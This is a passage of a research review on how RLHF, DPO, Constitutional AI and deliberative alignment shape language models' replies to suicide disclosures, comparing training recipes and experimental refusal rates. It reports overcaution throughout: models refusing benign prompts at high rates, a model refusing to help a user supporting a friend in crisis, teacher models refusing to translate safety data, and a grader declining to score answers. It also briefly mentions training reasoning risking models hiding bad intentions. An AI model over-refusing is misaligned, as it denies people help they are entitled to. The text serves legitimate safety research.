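Both RLHF and DPO can pass a judge's mistakes on to the trained model, so it matters who the judges were. Developers often disclose this in their technical reports. For Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023, people compared more than a million pairs of answers. In the best-documented open recipes of 2025 and 2026, language models do most of the judging and write many of the example answers. Developers disclose much less about suicide. When they mention self-harm in the reports, they mostly treat it as a type of request to refuse, and seldom as something a person might confide.

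### From human labels to model-written answers

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model family, describes classic RLHF. For SFT, Meta set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and got better results with 27,540 examples it had commissioned. For the preference data, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and recorded how much better the chosen answer was. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Meta then trained the assistant with PPO and rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers and trains on the highest-scoring one.

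Meta's annotation guidelines list self-harm and eating disorders among the risky topics. Annotators wrote prompts intended to provoke unsafe answers, so the data probably held far more harmful requests than disclosures of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Under the guidelines, a good answer first deals with any immediate danger, then explains the risks, then adds further information if possible. The first step suits a person in crisis, but explaining the risks of suicide to someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts is closer to the lecturing that the 988 crisis line advises against.

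The safety reward model ranked the answers as the annotators did in 94 per cent of the safety pairs where they had found one answer significantly better, but in only 55 per cent of those where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Such a model can probably distinguish a kind reply from a cruel one, but it may well fail to distinguish between two kind replies when only one asks whether the person is safe.

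Zephyr, a small chat model that Hugging Face released later in 2023, was trained with DPO on preferences based on scores from OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 instructions, each with four answers by different language models. GPT-4 had scored each answer. Zephyr's developers used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. The paper describes this as distillation from more capable models rather than learning from human feedback.

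One sample in *Zephyr* (2023) illustrates how DPO changed the model's tone. When asked to roast the user, the model after SFT cheerfully insults the user's taste in music and sense of humour. After DPO, it offers "constructive criticism", though much of it is still harsh.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), most of the fine-tuning data for Meta's next generation of models was itself model-generated. Human annotators supplied prompts, the latest Llama 3 model typically wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each, and a reward model picked the best for SFT. For DPO, Meta kept only pairs in which one answer was labelled better or significantly better than the other, and discarded pairs of similar answers. That rule should remove many of the near-identical pairs that Razin and colleagues found most likely to make a model refuse less.

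### Constitutional AI, step by step

The best-known procedure for replacing human judgements of harm comes from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, start with a model that human feedback has trained to be helpful but not harmless, and then proceed as follows:

1. **Critique and revision.** The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. The researchers ask it to criticise its own answer under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and then to rewrite the answer. They do this four times for each of 182,831 prompts.
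2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** A pretrained model learns to imitate the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
3. **AI labelling.** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model reads both, along with a principle such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label, so a close call can count as 60 to 40 instead of an outright win.
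4. **Reinforcement learning.** The researchers train a reward model on these labels and run the same reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

Only the harm labels came from AI. The reward model also learned from 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, all labelled by people. People also wrote the principles and 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and crowdworkers judged the finished models. The phrase "without human feedback" is therefore wrong for the original procedure as a whole, although later developers have automated more of it.

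Bai and colleagues wanted to fix a fault in Anthropic's earlier assistant, which often met sensitive subjects with canned lines such as "I can't answer that" because crowdworkers told to choose the more harmless answer had rewarded evasion. The new model was almost never evasive, but with too much training it added comforting boilerplate to most replies to provocative prompts. When asked about white supremacy, it rejected the idea, then assured the user that they were "valued and worthy" and offered to listen. In a conversation about suicide, the same words might be mistaken for empathy, although the model was using them with almost anyone.

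### gpt-oss and the Apertus models

OpenAI's gpt-oss models learned their safety rules through deliberative alignment. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI applied the method to its closed o-series models. Developers first train a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. To produce example answers, they give a model a prompt with the relevant safety rules in its instructions, have it reason about the rules and answer, and filter the results with a reward model that is also given the rules. No human writes or labels these examples. Before supervised fine-tuning, the developers delete the rules from the instructions but keep the reasoning that refers to them, so the model being trained has to learn their content. The same reward model then scores answers during reinforcement learning.

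People still write the rules, and the wording matters. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) includes a short self-harm policy. When a user indicates suicidal intent, the model should refuse to give instructions, respond with compassion, suggest helplines and professional support, and perhaps mention people close to the user. The policy covers three of the five codes that Shah and colleagues' clinicians drew up, namely empathy, encouragement to seek help, and resources. It omits the other two, which are naming the risk and inviting the person to keep talking. It also begins with a refusal to give instructions, even though someone who has only disclosed suicidal thoughts hasn't asked for any.

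Apertus, a family of models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, has unusually complete documentation. *Apertus* (2025) describes the first version. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B first classified prompts as controversial or uncontroversial. Five Llama and Qwen models and the fine-tuned Apertus model then wrote answers to about 450,000 prompts. A published reward model scored the answers to the 380,537 uncontroversial prompts, and Qwen3-32B rated each answer to the 72,698 controversial ones from 1 to 9 against the Swiss AI Charter, an 11-article statement of principles. The learning algorithm, QRPO, works offline like DPO but uses the scores themselves instead of preference pairs.

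The charter has an article on preventing harm, but none of its article headings mentions suicide or self-harm. The charter might not have influenced replies to disclosures much anyway. The classifier's definition of controversy was based on ideology, and "I keep thinking about ending my life" isn't an ideological statement, so such a message could easily have gone to the general reward model, which did not use the charter.

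*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer recipe with even less human judgement. The developers followed SFT with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, code, checkable instructions and similar tasks, and then used DPO on a prompt set that includes safety prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter model they used online DPO, in which the model wrote 12 answers to each prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored them for helpfulness alone, and the best and worst became a pair. The 70-billion-parameter model first went through offline DPO on answers from 24 models, which a larger Qwen model had scored for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Harmlessness was not scored separately in either stage.

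The smaller model had one more training stage, based on the charter. Qwen3.6-27B was given an answer and the charter, and generated comments on how to improve the answer. The training then moved the smaller model towards the word probabilities it would have produced if it had been given those comments. This stage used 8,354 safety prompts and took two hours. Xu and colleagues left it out of the 70-billion-parameter release because mathematics scores fell, and later found that a configuration error had caused the drop.

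| Model | Who judged the answers | Who wrote the answers that were judged | Main algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | People, through two reward models | Versions of Llama 2-Chat | SFT, rejection sampling, PPO |
| Zephyr | GPT-4 | Several other models | SFT, DPO |
| Llama 3 | People and reward models; earlier Llama 3 models as filters | Mostly Llama 3 models | SFT, DPO |
| gpt-oss (safety training) | A reward model that reads the written rules | A reasoning model, then the model in training | SFT, reinforcement learning |
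| Apertus 1.0 | A published reward model; Qwen3-32B with the charter | Llama and Qwen models, and Apertus | SFT, QRPO |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3.6-27B | The model in training | SFT, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, online DPO, charter stage |

Some open-weight models are now trained with prompts and feedback from other open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen models judged answers for both generations of the Swiss model Apertus. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, used Google's Gemma 4 to write more than a million safety prompts in 44 languages and OpenAI's gpt-oss to check them. A Swiss model can therefore acquire preferences that these companies trained into their own models, without anyone in Switzerland having chosen them.

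### What a student copies from its teacher

A student model picks up a teacher model's habits most directly by imitation. It learns the teacher's opening apology, paragraph lengths and closing disclaimer along with the substance. If the teacher ends every reply about suicide with the same two sentences and an American telephone number, a student trained on a few thousand of those replies will probably reproduce them, even for a user in Zurich who can't call the number. Preference training can also spread the habit if the judge consistently scores replies with the familiar message higher.

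Developers know about the problem and try to clean the data. Meta found that Llama 3's training data was overly apologetic, and adjusted the share of examples with phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize". The Apertus developers removed names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" from their first version's data, partly to keep the model from adopting other models' response styles. But removing names doesn't remove the phrasing, and Apertus's SFT mixture still had almost 300,000 examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

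A teacher model's refusals can also leave gaps in the training data. Neuwinger and colleagues report that safety-trained models often refuse to translate or rewrite harmful prompts, even when the purpose is to make safety data. The researchers avoided this by replacing the harmful words with placeholders before translation. A developer who asks a cautious model for sample conversations about suicide could similarly end up with few examples or with many copies of the refusal.

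The length of the example conversations also matters. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) compared two large public SFT datasets. Tulu 3's dataset drew on existing collections and filled gaps in areas such as safety with prompts generated by GPT-4o. In 95 per cent of its examples, there is a single question and answer. SmolTalk is 70 per cent multi-turn, and models wrote much of it. Examples that end after one reply can teach a model to provide a helpline, but give it no practice in responding when the person says, "I called, and nobody picked up." Djuhera and colleagues add that most post-training datasets, for open and closed models, are not public, so outsiders usually can't check for this kind of gap.

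Example answers written by people can also have the familiar style of a chatbot. Llama 2's report includes a safety example in which an annotator wrote both the prompt and the answer. The user asks for a brutal roast, and the answer begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot comply with that request", followed by advice on positive feedback.

### Is the policy more explicit when AI gives the feedback?

Bai and colleagues argue that written principles are easier to understand than human labels. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and even if the developer publishes them, nobody can read them all and summarise their combined effect. A list of principles fits on a page or two and is also easier to change. When the model became too accusatory, they rewrote some principles to discourage this, and its answers seemed to improve. A clinician could quickly see that the self-harm policy above includes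 no instruction to name the risk, but would have little hope of finding the same omission in a million comparisons.

But human feedback can follow written rules too, as it did with Llama 2's annotation guidelines. And a developer can use AI feedback without writing a safety policy at all. Apertus 1.5's online DPO judge scored helpfulness, so the standard for replies to a suicidal person was whatever that model rated as helpful. Even a written principle leaves a lot open: preferring what a wise and friendly person would say doesn't specify whether to ask directly about suicide. The suicide-prevention panels in Ross and colleagues' study favoured asking, but the labelling model decides by assigning two probabilities, with no explanation.

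Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say what role their human annotators play. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. On self-harm, annotators who extend the designers' judgement should follow the developer's policy. If they provide evidence of what helps, the developer should hire suicide-prevention specialists and perhaps people who have been suicidal. If they represent the public, the developer needs a cross-section of the population and shouldn't treat their disagreements as errors.

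The Apertus developers surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the model's charter. Of those who passed an attention check, 91 per cent said that a chatbot should always follow the article on preventing harm. This result supports a principle that hardly anyone would oppose. It does not help settle whether a chatbot should remind a suicidal person of the people who love them, a question on which Ross and colleagues' two panels differed sharply.

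OpenAI also criticises both RLHF and constitutional AI for using the written policy only to help produce labels, which leaves the model to infer the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment instead teaches the model the policy itself. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues in response that safety rules written like code can make a model too strict or brittle. For example, a model told to refuse all requests for cyberattacks would turn away a teacher setting a harmless exercise on a practice website. A rule to refuse all discussion of suicide methods could similarly stop a model from telling a parent what to lock away at home.

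The claim is half right. An AI judge needs written instructions, which a developer could publish, while human annotators can work from less. But those instructions may not state a policy on suicide. How well AI and human feedback work is a separate question that needs experiments on the same base model.

### What model cards disclose about self-harm

The gpt-oss model card is one of the few documents here with test results specifically on self-harm. OpenAI had language models grade whether replies were unsafe under its policies. On an older, easier test, 99.5 per cent of the larger model's replies on self-harm passed, and 98.4 per cent of the smaller model's. A harder test, with longer conversations closer to real use, has separate categories for "intent" and "instructions". In OpenAI's moderation categories, "intent" covers people who say that they are harming themselves or mean to, so the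 intent score is the closest thing to a score for replies to disclosures.

| Share of replies graded not unsafe, harder test | Self-harm intent | Self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 86.2% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 73.5% |

OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. Neither the score nor the unsafe rate distinguishes a cold or evasive reply from a good one if both are safe.

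OpenAI did not train gpt-oss's visible reasoning to be safe, because doing so might teach the model to hide bad intentions. In the model card, it warns developers not to show that reasoning to users unfiltered, but a person in crisis who runs the model at home through a simple interface may see it anyway. OpenAI also retrained the larger model as an attacker might, to find out how dangerous it could become in two areas, biological and chemical weapons and hacking. The card has no comparable estimate for self-harm.

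The Apertus 1.5 report has headings for manual pre-release tests on weapons, sexual abuse, disinformation and harmful health advice, among others. No heading mentions suicide or self-harm, though the health tests might touch on them.

Documentation like this is good evidence of what a developer intended and what went into the training, but much weaker evidence of how the resulting model behaves. OpenAI reports that deliberative alignment made its o1 model better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Neuwinger and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, trained with the same method, on prompts in 60 languages. The model complied with almost no harmful requests, but refused 31.8 per cent of the benign ones, against 3.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B and 3.2 per cent for Gemma 4. Both generations of the smaller Apertus model came with a commitment to the charter, yet from the first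 to the second, refusals of benign prompts rose from 10.2 to 25.1 per cent, while compliance with the original English harmful requests fell from 8.5 per cent to zero.

The refusal figures are probably too high, since human reviewers agreed with the "benign" label only 65 per cent of the time. The prompts were also requests rather than disclosures. Even so, nobody could have predicted differences this large from the recipes.

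## Training experiments that compare methods on the same base model

Training copies of one model in different ways and testing them on the same prompts can show which training choice made a model refuse, which published recipes can't. PPO has done better than DPO on safety in most of these experiments, though the gap has ranged from about 2 points to 44, and better data can nearly close it. DPO's own effect is harder to predict. In one experiment, DPO on the same preference pairs made three models refuse less and a fourth refuse more. In another, a model trained with DPO scored almost perfectly on its training data but complied with every harmful request it was tested on.

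### AI feedback and human feedback

The best-known early comparison of RLAIF and RLHF, by Lee and colleagues in 2023, tested the two methods on summarisation. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, credit that work with reaching human-level performance using AI preferences. The result may not carry over to conversations about self-harm, because a judge can check a summary against the original text but has no such text when assessing a reply to someone in despair.

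Li and colleagues at Tencent compared two kinds of AI feedback on a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2. The basic version was ordinary RLAIF, with GPT-3.5 as the judge and PPO as the training algorithm. In the hybrid version, the labelling model first checked answers to maths and multiple-choice questions against known solutions. The researchers also gave the assistant 14,000 harmful prompts, kept about 1,000 that drew harmful answers, and had the assistant rewrite those answers to be harmless, which created new preference pairs.

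Human evaluators then judged answers to 240 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They were satisfied with 62.9 per cent of answers before reinforcement learning, 58.3 per cent after basic RLAIF and 65.0 per cent after the hybrid version. In side-by-side comparisons, however, they preferred basic RLAIF to the starting model, with a win ratio of 58 per cent. The winning answers were mostly more detailed and better presented versions of already satisfactory answers, while other answers had picked up new errors. GPT-3.5 had agreed with human labels on 78 per cent of open questions but only 48 per cent of multiple-choice questions, where it tended to favour detail and style over correctness. A judge with this bias could prefer a well-organised exercise plan to a short reply that asks whether a suicidal person is safe.

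Safety made up only 20 of the 240 prompts. The evaluators were satisfied with the answers to 18 of them at the start, 19 after basic RLAIF and 20 after the hybrid version, but differences of one or two answers are weak evidence of improvement. The experiment also had no version trained on human labels, so it can't show whether people would have made better judges. Developers were tempted to replace human annotators because GPT-3.5 was much cheaper. It labelled nine answers to a prompt for about 0.32 yuan, while human annotators cost 6.3 yuan for a single pair.

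### PPO and DPO on the same safety data

The largest reported gap between PPO and DPO comes from Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They applied SFT to Llama 2 7B using Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, then trained copies on SafeRLHF, a preference dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The preferred answer in each pair was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Evaluation models that were released with the dataset but not used in training scored the answers. The safety rate below is the share of answers they rated safe, and the helpfulness score is relative to Beaver, a model released by the dataset's creators.

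| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after extra SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly generated answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |

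Plain DPO improved safety by only 14 points. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the model having learned to write like Alpaca, while the preference pairs contained a different kind of answer. Extra SFT on the dataset's safe answers before DPO added 16 points on its own.

Removing pairs in which both answers had the same safety label added another 24. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of two refusals, or of two non-refusals, caused the damage in their experiment. But the pairs with two safe answers had also taught the model which one was more useful, and helpfulness fell sharply without them. For self-harm, such pairs could teach a model to prefer an attentive reply over one that only gives a hotline number.

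In the last row, the model generated new answers before each round, a reward model labelled them, and the model trained in one round became the reference model for the next. Its safety then matched PPO's, but its helpfulness did not. Xu and colleagues devoted much of their paper to tuning PPO, but this probably doesn't explain PPO's advantage, because on a separate dialogue task even their untuned PPO scored 0.706 on an outside reward model, against 0.611 for DPO and 0.718 for tuned PPO.

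*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found a much smaller gap when it compared the two algorithms across several preference datasets, using the same base models and data for both. On average, PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety and 2.9 higher on coding, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Some of the data had little to do with safety, such as material from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A developer choosing between the algorithms should therefore not expect a 44-point difference, most of which reflects how badly plain DPO did with one particular combination of model and preference pairs.

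PPO can also make a model too cautious. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) represents a learned preference as a direction in which training moves the weights, so a developer can add more or less of it afterwards. Directions learned with PPO balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than those learned with DPO, but they tended to make the model too cautious. They were also less reproducible. On Llama 3.1 8B, the combined helpfulness directions from three random seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.257 under PPO and 0.999 under DPO, where 1 means the same direction.

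The starting model can matter as much as the algorithm. Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with plain DPO on the same kind of safety pairs, always marking the safer answer as preferred. They then gave both models 500 harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, rated 45.2 per cent of Mistral's answers and 78.3 per cent of Llama 3's as safe.

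Those rates rose to 82.1 and 87.3 per cent with Xiao and colleagues' fix, which trims both answers in a pair to equal length. The researchers suggest that the fix suits safety training because refusals and compliant answers usually differ in their opening words. The paper gives no scores from before DPO, so it isn't clear whether plain DPO had made Mistral safer or less safe. The classifier also passes any harmless answer, whether it is a refusal, an evasion or nonsense.

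### What DPO adds after SFT

Most developers use DPO after SFT rather than in place of it, so it is often more useful to know how DPO affects a model that has already had safety tuning. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues measured this effect in Hausa, a mainly West African language with more than 200 million speakers, in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026). They machine-translated 10,000 safety examples from English and had people correct 3,000 of them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT alone or with SFT followed by DPO, using either the corrected examples or the full set. They used Google's Gemini to judge the answers to 500 harmful and 200 benign prompts.

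| Version | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Quality of refusals (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 100% | 9.6% | 0.021 |
| SFT, corrected examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.238 |
| SFT, all examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.350 |
| SFT and DPO, corrected examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.023 |
| SFT and DPO, all examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.036 |

Every version had a refusal rate of 100 per cent on harmful prompts, including the untuned model, which wrote such poor Hausa that it often failed to engage with the prompt. Gemini rated 96.2 per cent of the untuned model's refusals as low in quality. SFT made the refusals more fluent but also made the model refuse far more benign prompts. Adding DPO cut the rate of these false refusals to 11.0 per cent, but 94 to 95 per cent of the refusals of harmful prompts were again low in quality.

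Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when. They reason that DPO rewards only a preference for one answer over another and gives the model no incentive to write well. However, with the corrected examples, the DPO version scores within about 2 points of the untuned model on false refusals, helpfulness and the quality of refusals. This could also mean that DPO undid the SFT, or that the small set of extra weights that held the SFT training was lost between stages. The published scores can't distinguish these possibilities from a genuine gain in judgement. Whatever the explanation, an incoherent reply doesn't help a person who discloses suicidal thoughts in Hausa, but the refusal rate would count it as safe.

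The larger, uncorrected dataset improved SFT but made almost no difference to DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that many of the dataset's pairs consisted of two safe answers, so DPO could learn little from them about the difference between safe and unsafe answers.

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) tested more models and counted refusals of both benign and harmful prompts, using about 12,000 prompts. Each model first went through SFT on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals, then DPO on 20,000 pairs. Half the pairs ranked a refusal above a harmful answer, and the other half ranked a helpful answer above a needless refusal. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of benign prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

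| Model | As released | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 |

SFT brought all four models to nearly the same refusal rate on harmful prompts. DPO then lowered refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts in the Qwen models and in ALLaM, an Arabic-centred model, and raised both in Llama. It mostly changed how willing the models were to refuse in general, and did little to help them tell which prompts deserved a refusal.

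Zbib and colleagues ran each DPO configuration only once, and one result suggests that chance can greatly affect the outcome. In an earlier set of preference pairs, the benign half compared two helpful answers, so it never marked a needless refusal as worse. Two Llama runs on this set differed in the order of examples in the training file, though the software probably reshuffled them anyway. One model refused 29.5 per cent of benign prompts and the other refused 74.8 per cent.

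SFT on refusals alone led every model to refuse more than 80 per cent of benign prompts within 30 training steps. A model that refuses this often would probably turn away most people who disclosed suicidal thoughts.

### Near-perfect training scores and no refusals

By contrast, Manacá-1B, a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, complied with almost every harmful request after ordinary SFT. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to fix this with DPO over two generations of the model. One used existing preference pairs that other models had written, and another used about 28,400 pairs from a public dataset.

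The remaining attempt, on the first-generation model, should have had the best chance because its pairs came from the model itself, with a good refusal set against the harmful answer the model had given. After 153 training steps, the model ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in nearly every pair. But when it wrote freely, it refused none of 16 new harmful requests and still complied with harmful prompts from its training data.

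The training figures show how this can happen. The preferred refusals gained 0.85 points of implied reward on average, which at β = 0.1 made a typical one about 5,000 times as likely. The average gap between preferred and rejected answers reached 1.03 points, which multiplies the odds of refusal over compliance by about 30,000. But if a refusal were originally a million times less likely than the harmful answer, it would still be about 30 times less likely after training. The problem here was the refusals' low starting probability, not likelihood displacement, because the refusals became more likely during training.

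Menezes and colleagues add that the training score compares two complete answers, whereas in normal use the model generates its answer starting from the first word. If "Sure" is still the most likely first word, the model does not produce any of the thousands of refusals that have become more probable.

SFT on refusals, which trains that first word directly, succeeded on the second-generation model, though it took three tries to find the right mixture. Trained on 1,539 refusal examples and little general material, the model refused all 16 harmful test prompts but also 50 per cent of 34 legitimate ones. When general instructions made up almost half the mixture, over-refusal fell to 23.5 per cent, but the model still refused some well-meaning users, including one who wanted to help a friend in crisis. Over-refusal fell to 11.8 per cent after the researchers added more helpful examples and repeated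 the ones about crises.

On a larger test, the finished model refused 97.2 per cent of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2 per cent of 184 legitimate ones. When the researchers read the six answers to harmful prompts that hadn't registered as refusals, they found only one real safety failure. SFT and DPO used different examples, so the experiment doesn't directly compare the two algorithms. It still shows that developers whose model hardly ever refuses should check the model's answers before trusting a DPO training curve.

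### Refusals lost to ordinary chat preferences

DPO can also weaken refusal unintentionally. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six versions of an early checkpoint of the small model OLMo-2-1B by giving each a final 500 million tokens of pretraining on a different kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety material. The safety material contained descriptions of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticisms of those answers. All six then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 AI-scored pairs from UltraFeedback.

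After SFT, the web version refused 89.5 per cent of harmful requests across three benchmarks and the safety version refused 88.2 per cent. DPO then lowered the web version's rate by 32.2 points, to about 57 per cent, and the safety version's by 24.0 points, to about 64 per cent. A developer who tested the two versions only after SFT would not have seen that the safety version would refuse more after DPO.

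The safety text helped only when it came last. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the same safety and web text in opposite orders, and refusal fell far less on all three benchmarks in the version trained on the safety text last. Text about values and the proper conduct of AI models did not consistently protect against this loss, although it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text.

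They also repeated DPO with human judgements in place of AI scores, using about 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from anonymous models. This time the web version lost 9.1 points and the safety version lost 6.8. The human dataset was much smaller and training lasted about 160 steps instead of 469, so these results don't show that human feedback weakens refusals less than AI feedback does. The web version lost roughly 0.06 points per step with human votes and 0.07 with AI scores.

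Reinforcement learning also reduced refusals. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train both versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both versions learned the task equally well, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web version and 6.1 points in the safety version. A second arithmetic task had a similar effect. Neither the chat preference training nor the arithmetic training rewarded the models for keeping the refusals they had learned in SFT, so a developer can weaken safety tuning while improving something else.

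Released models may lose much less of their tendency to refuse unsafe prompts. The early checkpoint had seen only about 49 billion tokens. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a checkpoint that had seen 4 trillion, the advantage of safety text shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5, measured on the uncleaned prompts. After DPO, the fully pretrained web version still refused 84.7 per cent of the unsafe prompts in one benchmark, XSTest, whereas the early version had lost 51.9 points and so refused fewer than half.

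The protection also extended to unwarranted refusals. In the main experiment, the safety version refused more harmless prompts than the web version, and a classifier that judged the harm in the answers found little difference between the two versions. Someone disclosing suicidal thoughts may be worse off talking to a model that keeps all its refusals, including the unwarranted ones.

### Why the results conflict

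The results disagree partly because the preference pairs differ. A model learns something about safety from pairs that contrast a refusal with compliance, but mainly style from pairs of two refusals, and ordinary chat pairs may make it more obliging. Xu and colleagues got better results when they chose better pairs. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, likewise found that adding safety pairs or filtering them for contrast made DPO-trained models safer, although over-refusal rose from 20.5 to 27.7 per cent on average across three models.

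The model's behaviour before DPO also matters. Manacá almost always complied, so safe answers were very rare, and DPO didn't make them common enough. Razin and colleagues' models already refused most harmful requests, and DPO made them refuse less. DPO can fail at both extremes, and the training curve would look good in either case. Xu and colleagues' extra round of SFT addressed the rarity of safe answers by making them common enough for DPO to work with.

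Building training pairs from the model's own answers, as developers are often advised to do, worked for Xu and colleagues, made no difference for Manacá and backfired for Razin and colleagues. Xu and colleagues trained in rounds, each of which could correct the effects of the one before, whereas Razin and colleagues used a single batch of answers. Manacá's pairs targeted mistakes the model actually made, but they also relied on good refusals that it would hardly ever have given unprompted. Using the model's own answers seems to help most when the model already produces some good ones and someone keeps checking its answers as it changes.

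Chance accounts for some of the rest. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) put 150 small models through the same safety post-training. The random seed of that post-training explained 19 per cent of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse, and differences between pretraining runs on the same data explained another 32 per cent. A gap of a few points between two single runs, as in the Arabic experiment, is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm's effect.

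### Self-harm in pooled scores

None of these experiments reports a separate score for self-harm in its main results. Their scores combine many kinds of danger, so a model could improve on requests about weapons and get worse on suicide without changing the total. The Hausa dataset has six categories of prompts, and the closest to self-harm is "psychological manipulation", which covers psychological harm and mental manipulation. The most relevant observation is Manacá's refusal to help with a friend in crisis, which the researchers came across while looking for needless refusals.

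The scoring methods would also need work before anyone used them on disclosures. Claude graded Manacá's answers on a general benchmark that included six safety prompts. For two of those prompts, it declined to give a score regardless of the answer, and earlier reports from the project had left them out of the average without saying so. If a grader also declined to score answers to messages about suicide, a test could lose the results it was designed to collect.

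Zbib and colleagues had people read 44 answers that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts. The readers judged 25 to be harmful and four to be safe redirections. The rest were either confused or only partial refusals. Counting refusals would put all 44 in the same category, although a safe redirection might be what a suicidal person needs.

Lu and colleagues' main refusal detector searches the first 300 characters of an answer for ten phrases, including "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". It works well on harmful requests, where its labels matched a trained classifier's at least 97 per cent of the time. It would fail badly on disclosures of self-harm, because a reply that opens "I'm glad you told me, and I'm sorry it has been this bad" would count as a refusal.

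## Measurements of models released after each training stage

Small experiments can isolate one training choice, but few train a model the way a developer would. The Allen Institute for AI publishes a copy of its OLMo models after each training stage, so researchers can measure how behaviour changes through a full-scale recipe. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, SFT cut the unsafe rate from more than a third to between 3 and 14 per cent. DPO then raised it by 2 to 4 percentage points, and reinforcement learning had mixed effects. A test of a larger OLMo model suggests that DPO may also make refusals depend less on what came earlier in the conversation. Each stage changed both the data and the algorithm, so these measurements can't separate the effect of DPO from the effect of its data.

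### What the OLMo developers publish

Most developers of open-weight models release the finished weights, and perhaps the base model, but not the versions in between. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on OLMo 2, lists the release of the weights, full training data, code, recipes and logs, and thousands of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a similarly complete release for the next generation. Both generations were post-trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

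Outsiders can therefore test the model after each stage, look up the data used in that stage, and repeat the training. *WildTrace* reran all three stages of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model on the published data, though its SFT, unlike the developers', began from the base model.

*Represented but misread* (2026) also used stage-by-stage checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning before DPO. A safety test of those checkpoints could help show whether a change after DPO comes from DPO itself or from its place in the training sequence.

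### The OLMo 3 recipe

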